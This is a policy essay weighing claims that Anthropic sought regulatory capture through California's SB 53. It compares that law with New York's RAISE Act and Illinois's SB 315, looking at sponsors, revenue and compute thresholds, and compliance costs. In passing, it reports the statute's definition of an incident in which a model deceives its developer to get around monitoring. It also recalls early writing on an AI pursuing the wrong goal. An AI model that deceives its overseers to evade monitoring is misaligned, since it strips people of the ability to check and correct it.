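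Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told readers his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. He put Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same group, and contrasted them with unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. Neither Hoffman's post nor Sacks's reply contained an argument about any particular rule. Hoffman does not always support AI regulation. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, lists him among the influential billionaires who opposed the bill.

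The best-known politician on Anthropic's side was Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. He praised the company on 8 September, five weeks before Sacks's post, so he was not replying to it. In KQED's report on Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, he called the company a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation, and said that other companies' positions on safety could be hard to predict, but "Never Anthropic". He said this although he had needed Anthropic's endorsement for SB 1047 the year before and had not clearly got it.

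In November, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The reply addresses the charge that the funder is hostile to technology, but not the question of who gains from the rules its grantees support.

The policy writer Anton Leicht was puzzled that Sacks had picked this fight. He saw safety advocates as the most pro-technology of Sacks's opponents and the least tied to the left, and thought people who want to protect jobs from AI should have bothered Sacks more. Leicht blamed old quarrels within Silicon Valley for the conflict, as well as the safety advocates' own mistakes, overreach and hasty political alliances. He recommended that the two sides make a deal while they still could.

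Mowshowitz said he would love a compromise in theory. But a deal would presumably trade federal preemption of state laws for federal safety rules, and he doubted the administration would offer substantial rules or enforce them fairly. He also expected the attacks to continue, and thought even a fair bargain would be too weak for what was coming. He wrote that a compromise could at best "help lay a foundation" for stronger measures later, which lends some support to the suspicion that today's requests will be followed by larger ones.

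### Who was behind the California bills

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by bringing the proposal to a legislator or campaigning for it as an official backer. If Anthropic were "principally responsible" for state AI law, one might expect it or an organisation close to it to be among the sponsors of the two bills that mattered most, SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. Astral Codex Ten lists the sponsors of SB 1047, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists those of SB 53.

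| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
| AI developers in support | xAI; accounts of Anthropic's final position differ | Anthropic |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress; three other business groups opposed it unless amended |
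| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

None of the sponsors is an AI company. Teenagers founded Encode Justice as a youth movement on AI. The Economic Security group is a progressive nonprofit whose main interest was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who can't raise venture capital. Both bills included CalCompute. A plan to protect incumbents would be unlikely to do so, because the cluster would make computing power cheaper for newcomers.

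Of the sponsors of SB 1047, the 2024 bill, the Center for AI Safety has the clearest industry tie, and it is to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, was an adviser to xAI, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks gave up about $20 million in equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. The case that xAI was behind the bill is stronger than the case against Anthropic, but it is still weak, because Musk had worried about AI for years before he owned an AI company.

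The opposition to SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with the accusation. Critics called the bill a plot by big AI companies, and then OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Big AI companies as a whole did not want the bill, though it could still have helped another large developer while hurting those three.

### Anthropic's record as evidence of motive

A company that wanted regulation to shut out its competitors would back strict, costly rules, try to have them cover small firms, and stay friendly with the officials who enforce them.

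On SB 1047, Anthropic did almost the opposite of what it was accused of and asked for a weaker bill. Amodei told KQED that the company had seen "a good idea at the heart of it" but feared that precise testing requirements would be too rigid and soon out of date. Sources disagree about Anthropic's final position. Astral Codex Ten says it supported the bill after Wiener took its feedback into account. Mowshowitz says it became mildly positive in return for changes and conspicuously did not endorse the bill. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* says it opposed the bill. Amodei said he had "mixed feelings", which fits Mowshowitz's version best. In all three accounts, Anthropic did not campaign wholeheartedly for the stricter law, and this is the best evidence in its favour.

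Anthropic could have wanted SB 53 out of sincere concern for safety or to raise its rivals' costs, since either motive would lead it to want rivals held to a standard it already met. Amodei told KQED that the testing and disclosure the bill required were things "Anthropic actually already does". Wiener's office similarly said in a press release that the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law to create "a level playing field".

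SB 53 probably could not raise those costs by much, though, because the large rivals had made the same voluntary commitments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as "very light-touch". The bill requires large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no standard they must meet.

By the time Anthropic endorsed the bill, amendments had dropped mandatory independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $7 billion, so the maximum penalty for a violation was about 0.014% of that. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, the amended bill could do little to hurt a competitor like Google.

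The accusers' better argument concerns the laws that could follow SB 53. Amodei told KQED that the law could go further, and Clark called it a source of evidence for federal rules. Krishnan complained that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. Amodei's statement partly supports that complaint. He said that most of America's leading AI labs have their headquarters in the state, and a state law that binds those companies is close to a national law. But Anthropic said publicly and repeatedly that it wanted a national law, so "sneak in" does not accurately describe Anthropic's own conduct.

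Opposing the moratorium also fits both readings. Anthropic had to keep the states free to pass laws whether it wanted those laws for commercial reasons or because it thought that some regulation was urgent and Congress was stuck. Its spending on lobbying in Washington doesn't show which reading is right. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first. The moratorium fight took place in that quarter, which may explain the rise. OpenAI spent more in all of 2024 than Anthropic had spent in 2025 when the article was published.

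Mowshowitz relied most on the quarrel with the White House. He found it "utterly laughable" that a company would seek capture by defying the president's own AI adviser. The quarrel did hurt Anthropic, and a purely commercial company would probably have dropped the subject. But Amodei's statement weakened this argument. The more he showed that Anthropic had contracts, summits and shared goals with the administration, the less its independence seemed to have hurt it. Gizmodo looked at the same list of partnerships in October and concluded that there was not much tension between Anthropic and the administration.

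The consequences for Anthropic became much more serious in 2026, when the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes take a large commercial risk over a principle. But it concerned rules for military and intelligence uses of AI, not state safety laws, so it is only indirect evidence about why the company backed SB 53.

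### What sincerity settles

Most outside observers thought Clark and Amodei meant what they said. One was Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, who mentioned no stake in Anthropic. After many years of weighing corporate claims, he judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that the two men "aren't faking it". He thought Sacks and Clark disagreed about the technology itself. Sacks saw steady improvement in a competitive market, while Clark saw systems that might learn to improve themselves.

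These are opinions about character from people who had no access to Anthropic's private messages. Some stronger evidence supports them. Clark and Amodei wrote about an AI system pursuing the wrong goal in 2016, years before they founded Anthropic and had anything to gain from a California safety law. Clark's speech was also a strange choice for a lobbying campaign. He compared AI to a hammer that comes off the factory line and says "I am a hammer, how interesting!", and a company trying to scare moderate legislators would surely have asked him to cut that. But he first gave the speech to a friendly conference audience, where sounding strange carried little risk. Together, this evidence makes deliberate deception unlikely, though it can't rule out a mixture of belief and convenience.

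The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried, but argued that this made the company hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. In a debate that Albergotti describes, he said that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, defended Anthropic as well placed to work on safety, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Shapira thought Anthropic's concern for safety made the AI race look acceptable and wanted more alarm from the company, which is nearly the reverse of Sacks's complaint.

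Sacks's claim of fear-mongering therefore looks weak. But Anthropic's preferred rules might still favour Anthropic, because a company can honestly believe that the right law is the one that matches its own practices.

### The counter-charge

Several people who replied made similar accusations against their accusers. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a handful of Peter Thiel's business associates and executives from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI, a data company, "literally occupy every key AI position" in the US government while lecturing others about regulatory capture. Mowshowitz accused Sacks of seeking "regulatory arbitrage", in which investors profit because their companies escape rules that apply to everyone else.

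"Every key AI position" is an exaggeration, but Krishnan and Sacks both came from venture capital, and Sacks had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Gizmodo reported that in July 2025 Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, led or joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron pointed out in its press release that "White House AI adviser David Sacks" had co-founded Craft. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had exceeded the 130 days he was allowed to serve as a special government employee.

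Silicon Valley executives and investors were also spending on elections. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported that they were putting more than $100 million into the super PAC. The Center had sponsored SB 1047 and was not neutral, but Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, gave a similar figure. That amount is over a hundred times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025.

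In response, Sacks and Craft said they had sold large parts of their AI and crypto investments. Sacks's stated reason for his policy was that China is the only other country with the talent and resources to beat the United States in AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. Krishnan said safety advocates had had influence themselves and were angry to have lost it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's concession about the Biden administration supports Krishnan's claim that they had influence.

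An official who sells "large chunks" of a portfolio may still hold the rest, and Vultron shows how a firm can use his title to its advantage whether or not he does anything for it. But a conflict of interest is not enough to show capture. By the test that Wei and colleagues use, the critics would have to name a policy that industry influence produced and that harmed the public. The moratorium was the obvious candidate in 2025, but the Senate removed it.

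A state bill from the same autumn shows why the second half of the test matters. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children, after Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups lobbied hard against it. Mowshowitz was making the counter-charge that same week, and the veto appeared to fit it, but after reading the bill he decided that the lobbyists seemed to be right. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot would have covered ChatGPT and perhaps teaching software, and it set a standard that might have been impossible to meet. If industry pressure can kill a bad bill, then evidence of that pressure does not by itself prove regulatory capture, and the same rule has to apply when the pressure comes from Anthropic.

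The two charges differ because Anthropic had to persuade legislators, who could and did ignore it, while Sacks and Krishnan held office and could shape federal policy directly. Their critics therefore did not need to prove that anyone had gained access. In the two officials' defence, an elected president chose them openly, and their opinions on regulation were already publicly known.

### Safety practices as a way to avoid rules

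Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies can use safety to escape regulation, whereas Sacks thought that Anthropic used it to get regulation. Both researchers have posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, a leading centre for safety research, so their criticism comes from within the field.

Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing programs such as Napster and KaZaA. A company can reduce the burden of a law by designing its technology so that the law no longer applies or is hard to enforce, which Wu calls avoidance, or by working to change the law, usually through lobbying. Yew and Judge add that companies can also use technology to change the law.

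Yew and Judge give encryption as an example of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy and also avoids the expense of answering subpoenas for those messages. They list open model releases, alignment techniques and safety evaluations as examples of change. Evaluations are the most relevant to Anthropic. If a company runs its own tests and promises to act on certain results, regulators may come to see it as the technical authority and accept its promises in place of binding law. The company can also argue that the science is too young for firm rules. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, which cited the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023.

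Unlike Sacks's reading, this one explains why Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047, which is the strongest evidence against his theory. It also fits SB 53, which lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it. Anthropic's request for lighter rules therefore doesn't clear it of the accusation, because it may have wanted those rules for its own benefit.

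Yew and Judge describe how a safety technique can keep regulators away, which it can do while also making a model safer. They don't claim that the techniques fail or that companies are lying about why they use them, so their argument cannot show that Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 out of self-interest. Amodei may simply have been right that fixed tests would go out of date.

Anthropic's conduct in 2025 also fits their theory less well than its conduct in 2024. It lobbied against the moratorium, which a company hoping to keep safety voluntary would have welcomed. It then supported a statute that turned its voluntary commitments into legal duties, with penalties for breaking them. Anthropic helped keep those duties light, but it could have stayed silent, as most of its competitors did, rather than support any.

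## Do size thresholds protect startups?

Amodei's most concrete answer to Sacks was that SB 53 does not apply to startups. In his October statement, he described the law as "written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M". If he was right, SB 53 cannot raise a startup's costs, and the accusers lose their main example of a rule that favours incumbents. He was nearly right, though some companies below the threshold do have duties under the act. Those duties are light, few companies have them, and the act sets no fine for a small company that neglects them.

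### Two tiers of duties in SB 53

The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sorts companies by computing power and revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

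Revenue therefore matters only if a company has crossed the compute threshold. A bank with $50 billion in revenue and no frontier model has no duties under the act, and neither does a startup that trains a model with 10^25 operations. Amodei's sentence omits companies that have crossed the threshold but have less than $500 million in revenue.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must do four things:

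- Publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer.
- Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
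- Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- Let the employees who handle these risks report a serious danger or a breach of the act without retaliation, and tell them that they have this right.

A California Legislature analysis of the bill also assigns incident reports to "any frontier model developer", so the lower tier was no drafting accident.

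In an ordinary year, none of this should cost much. A company that already publishes a model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release, can put the required details there. Critical safety incidents should be rare. Most of the definition covers actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. That part could be hard for a small company, because someone on staff has to be able to recognise such behaviour.

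Large frontier developers have all these duties and many more. They must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, protect its weights, use outside evaluators and manage the risks of using it inside the company. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and run an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns.

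The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law, but the act provides no fine. Employees of a smaller developer can still sue to stop retaliation and recover legal fees if they win. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

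So Amodei misdescribed the statute in a way that favoured Anthropic. The legislature was more careful in its statement of purpose. It wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", which does not rule out burdening a small company that reaches the frontier. Anthropic had also been vaguer in September, when it wrote of exemptions for startups and smaller companies without saying that they covered every company below $500 million.

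### Three companies under the act

Three imaginary companies illustrate the difference between the tiers. The first is a laboratory with $7 billion in revenue, Anthropic's annualised figure in October 2025. The other two are startups with $40 million in revenue each. One startup trains its own model with more than 10^26 operations, and the other sells a legal research tool built on a model it rents from the laboratory.

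| Duty under SB 53 | Large laboratory | Startup training above the compute line | Startup building on a rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework, with yearly review | Yes | No | No |
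| Risk assessment summaries for the public and the state | Yes | No | No |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No | No |
| Civil penalty in the act | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |

Most AI startups resemble the legal research company, which is exempt from SB 53 regardless of revenue because it has trained no frontier model. It would still be exempt if its sales grew to $600 million.

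A startup that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it is probably in the same position. The act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so another company's 10^26 operations should not count against the startup. But the rule for adding up training compute also mentions changes to "a preceding foundation model", so this reading could be disputed, and a court might have to settle it.

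A startup controlled by a large company can also fall into the upper tier, because the two count as affiliates and the parent's revenue is included. Raising money does not have that effect unless the investor gains control, since only revenue counts toward the threshold. A new laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a model as large as any of Anthropic's, and stay in the lower tier as long as its revenue stayed below the threshold. It's hard to see why a company trying to suppress well-funded rivals would endorse that threshold.

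A startup that trains a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations has probably spent more on that model than most startups ever raise, even if it used newer chips that lower the cost. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for the processors that developers used in 2024 and 2025, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $139 million.

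### Which companies the law reaches in 2026

Nobody has published an official list of frontier developers, and many companies do not disclose how much computing power they use. The best available count is in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It uses training compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch was tracking three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that in practice the California law would cover only xAI and OpenAI.

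That count is almost certainly too low. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said SB 53 would govern it, and the company is unlikely to be wrong about that. Epoch can only count models for which it has enough information to make an estimate. SB 53 also counts the compute a developer adds after the original run, which is even harder for outsiders to observe. CSIS made two other errors about the law. It gave the starting date as January 2027, a year late, and it said the act covers only developers above the revenue line, the same mistake Amodei made.

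No company on CSIS's short list falls in the middle tier, so the duties that Amodei overlooked may apply to very few companies in 2026, or none. That number could grow quickly. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a guide to Illinois's version of the law by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports a projection that about 30 models will exceed the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models' developers will presumably be small.

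New York will publish the first official list of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2027, its law requires regulators to name those that have registered, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The list will not show who is in the lower tier, because smaller developers don't have to register.

### The versions in New York and Illinois

Anthropic had drafted its own proposal in 2025, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, as a model for federal, state or foreign law. Like SB 53, it would apply only to the largest AI systems and developers. CSIS ranks it among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and notes with some surprise that it alone lacked security measures such as protection for model weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe those measures, which is a light duty but makes the act Anthropic endorsed stricter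 in this respect than its own proposal.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different threshold. An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered a developer that had trained a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It had no revenue test, so a laboratory that met these spending thresholds would have had the full set of duties even if it had no customers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, points out in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) that this version also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. (TFAIA is SB 53's formal abbreviation.) The Forum adds that SB 53 might reach more companies than this version of RAISE, because California created a separate tier for smaller developers.

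Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's two tiers and both of its thresholds. It also exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research.

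Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It uses the same tiers, but large frontier developers must also pay an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. California and New York had both considered outside audits and dropped them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
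| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Accounts differ |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers | Large developers |
| Independent audits | Optional | Optional | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
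| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

CSIS says Illinois requires incident reports within 15 days, while Airia, a vendor of AI software for businesses, says 72 hours. New York applies the 72-hour deadline to every frontier developer, including small ones, and the period begins when the company has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has happened. The shorter deadline matters most to small developers because a startup with 30 employees may have to stop other work to investigate, while a laboratory with a legal department can work through a weekend.

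New York left out California's protection for employees who report dangers, so its lower tier has fewer requirements in that respect. Like California's, RAISE's civil penalties for failing to file reports or follow frameworks apply only to large frontier developers.

### A fixed cost on either side of the line

Suppose that complying with all the duties costs $1 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 10% of revenue for a startup with $10 million, 0.2% for a company with $500 million and about 0.014% for one with $7 billion. A law with no threshold would therefore cost a large company's smaller rivals a much greater share of their revenue.

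Under SB 53's threshold, the startup no longer pays the $1 million, though it still bears the cost of the four basic duties if it trains above the compute line. The heaviest burden as a share of revenue now falls on the company just over the $500 million line, which pays 14 times the share that the $7 billion company pays. That ratio is $7 billion divided by $500 million, so it would be the same if the cost were more or less than $1 million, but it grows as the leaders' revenue grows. If the larger company had $70 billion in revenue, the ratio would be 140.

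Although the ratio is 14, both costs are very small shares of revenue. Few companies would turn away customers to save $1 million on sales of $500 million. The jump would start to matter if compliance cost far more. At $25 million a year, the challenger would lose 5% of its revenue, which could decide whether it makes a profit, while the $7 billion company would lose less than 0.4%.

The only available estimate of what such a law costs each company is rough. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several large language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, took the wide range as a sign that nobody could predict its cost.

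AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an earlier study of official cost estimates, reports that California used a rate of $91.14 an hour for a software developer when it assessed its rules on automated decisions. At that rate, his figures imply that the first year of RAISE would cost between about $98,000 and $256,000. Lawyers charge more, and at $500 an hour the highest estimate would come to $1.4 million. The illustrative $1 million is therefore within the range, though towards the top.

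These numbers are limited in two ways. Language models produced them, and Rinehart checked the method only by comparing such estimates with official ones for three other AI bills. The initial costs were often similar, but the models' estimates of ongoing costs were higher. The hours are also for the June 2025 draft of RAISE, which required outside audits, five years of detailed testing records and an annual review, and set fines of up to $15 million. SB 53 requires less. If the estimates for RAISE are roughly right, SB 53 should cost a large developer well under $1 million a year in staff time, and a small one a fraction of that. Figures from companies that have complied would be better evidence, and SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026.

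### What happens when a challenger crosses $500 million

California's SB 53 bases its revenue test on the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It must then provide a safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use and a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. The law provides no grace period, although a company can usually predict months ahead that its revenue will pass the threshold.

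Illinois delays its most expensive requirement, an independent audit, until 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Ninety days is a short time to find an auditor, since very few exist and the established laboratories may have already hired the best ones.

New York adds a cost that could fall unevenly. Large frontier developers must fund the office that oversees them, and the statute divides the bill into "pro rata shares" without specifying what the shares are based on. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten companies register. If they split the bill equally, each owes $1 million, and a company that has just qualified with $500 million in revenue pays 14 times as large a share of its revenue as a company with $7 billion. Basing the shares on revenue would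 remove that disadvantage. New York's regulators will probably have to choose between the two methods, and their choice is worth watching for regulatory capture because large companies will have an incentive to lobby for equal shares.

Legislators could soften the jump at the threshold by phasing in the extra duties over two years or by tying fees to revenue. None of the three states has adopted a general phase-in, and the sums may be too small for anyone to have demanded one.

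### Fifty state regimes

Palihapitiya's objection to fifty separate state regimes still applies even if every state exempts small companies, because the exemptions could all differ. Clark and Anthropic replied that they preferred federal rules, but that doesn't help startups until Congress acts, and Anthropic had opposed the moratorium that would have blocked state rules in the meantime.

By mid-2026 the patchwork of frontier-model laws was smaller than Palihapitiya feared. Three states had passed such laws, and their definitions matched. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law "largely tracks" the other two. New York's law would have used a different threshold, but Hochul's amendments replaced it with the matching one. A developer can use most of a single safety framework in all three states, and may be able to use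 one transparency report with small changes.

SB 53 also has provisions to limit duplication. It blocks California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard, if one is created. New York has a similar provision but still requires a copy of each federal report.

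The laws still set different deadlines for reporting incidents, only Illinois requires audits, and New York lets its regulators write further rules, whereas California's agency can only recommend changes to the definitions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring says the laws apply to a developer anywhere if users in those states can access its models.

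Small recurring costs could add up for a company in the lower tier. If each state required $20,000 of legal work a year, a startup would pay $60,000 a year for three states and $1 million for fifty. For the startup with $40 million in revenue, $1 million is 2.5% of revenue, even though every state had exempted it from the heavier duties. Revenue thresholds do not solve this problem, which only identical state laws or a federal law would fix.

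Michigan could break the pattern with a pending bill, H.B. 4668, that has no revenue threshold. CSIS reports that it would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on a model's compute and over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months, and would require outside audits. A laboratory that spent that much would have the same obligations as OpenAI, even if it had no sales. The bill is far from passing, and CSIS thinks legislators may soften it, as happened in New York. Massachusetts is considering a bill with California's thresholds.

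Most of the state AI rules that an ordinary startup faces come from laws other than these. A company that sells a hiring tool or a chatbot may have to comply with several of those other laws, whatever its size. Sacks and Palihapitiya's complaint about those compliance costs was reasonable, but it is weak against Anthropic, since SB 53 adds nothing to what such a company has to do.

### Lines that legislators can move

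An accuser can accept that today's thresholds protect startups but argue that they are temporary. SB 53 partly supports this suspicion. Its findings state that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that additional legislation may then be necessary. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

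Anthropic wanted SB 53 to be more flexible. In its endorsement, the company called the compute threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but worried that it might miss some powerful models. It also asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and said regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Anthropic openly wanted to build on the bill, and lowering the threshold would be one way to do that, so people who distrust the company have good reason to quote this passage.

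Pressure to include smaller developers also came from people with no stake in Anthropic. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he said small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The concern is reasonable. If a $40 million startup can build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the startup's modest revenue doesn't make the model any safer. Exempting small companies conflicts directly with covering every dangerous model, and SB 53 favours the small companies for now.

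The procedure for changing SB 53's thresholds gives startups some protection. The Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can amend the act. The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance which tier it will be in, and it must take advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. An earlier draft of the bill had the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers, but they would still not have counted as large developers until the legislature passed a new law. The European Union gives startups less protection, because its AI Office can directly designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties.

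So far, legislators have moved the thresholds to cover fewer companies. New York replaced a spending test with a $500 million revenue test, which released some well-funded companies from the main duties. But the duties on companies above the thresholds have grown. California dropped the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that was in SB 1047 and the outside audits that were in a draft of SB 53, and then New York adopted the deadline and Illinois adopted the audits. This is some evidence that light laws lead to heavier ones, but also that the added duties have fallen mainly on large developers, except for the shorter incident deadline.

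The compute tier can widen without any action by legislators, because the threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations while computing gets cheaper every year. If the projection of more than 200 models by 2030 is right, a threshold that covers a handful of companies in 2026 will cover many more within four years, including some that are far from the frontier by then. The startups among them would have only the basic duties. Accusers who want to protect small developers have a better case for raising the threshold regularly than for repealing the law, and they can make that case during the annual review.

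### Customers, auditors and industry practice

A law can still burden companies it doesn't cover. Airia predicts that the Illinois duties will "flow downstream through contracts and procurement" to businesses that use frontier models. Airia has an interest in worrying those businesses, but the mechanism is plausible. A laboratory that must report incidents by a deadline may require its customers to report problems quickly, keep records or accept inspections, and the legal research startup would have little power to refuse.

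Higher prices are a smaller worry. If Anthropic passed on the whole $1 million to its roughly 300,000 business customers, each would pay an average of about $3.30 more a year. Large customers would pay more and small ones less, but the increase would be too small for any startup to notice. Even a cost of $25 million comes to about $83 per customer. Competition would do little to stop Anthropic from passing on the cost, because most of its competitors face similar costs under these laws.

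The more persistent problem is that the rules may entrench the leading companies' existing practices, many of which SB 53 made legal duties. The act requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a few companies currently form that consensus. CSIS says the same firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, gave their views on nearly all the frameworks it studied. The bills that became law mirrored industry practice, and stricter ones failed.

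SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own tests and thresholds, which reduces the danger that the act will shut out challengers. A challenger that finds a cheaper way to make its models safe can write that method into its framework and follow it. The act would hinder challengers much more if it required every developer to use one company's evaluations, such as Anthropic's.

Audits could take some of that freedom away. An auditor in Illinois will check a developer's compliance with the act's framework requirements, and auditors tend to base their idea of a good framework on their past clients. Their first clients will be the established laboratories. An auditor may then expect a company that crosses $500 million in 2029 to have the procedures, documents and staff of a company ten times its size, although the statute does not require them.

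The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. On a cynical reading, they accepted a cost that would hurt the next challenger more than it hurt them. If an audit costs $2 million, a challenger just reaching the bill's revenue threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue, while the laboratory with $7 billion in revenue would pay about 0.03%. But both companies would also be paying outsiders to look for their mistakes and risking fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which would be odd if their only aim were to burden a future competitor. The audits do not start until 2028, so their actual cost is still unknown.

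## Who pays for safety work, and what was disclosed?

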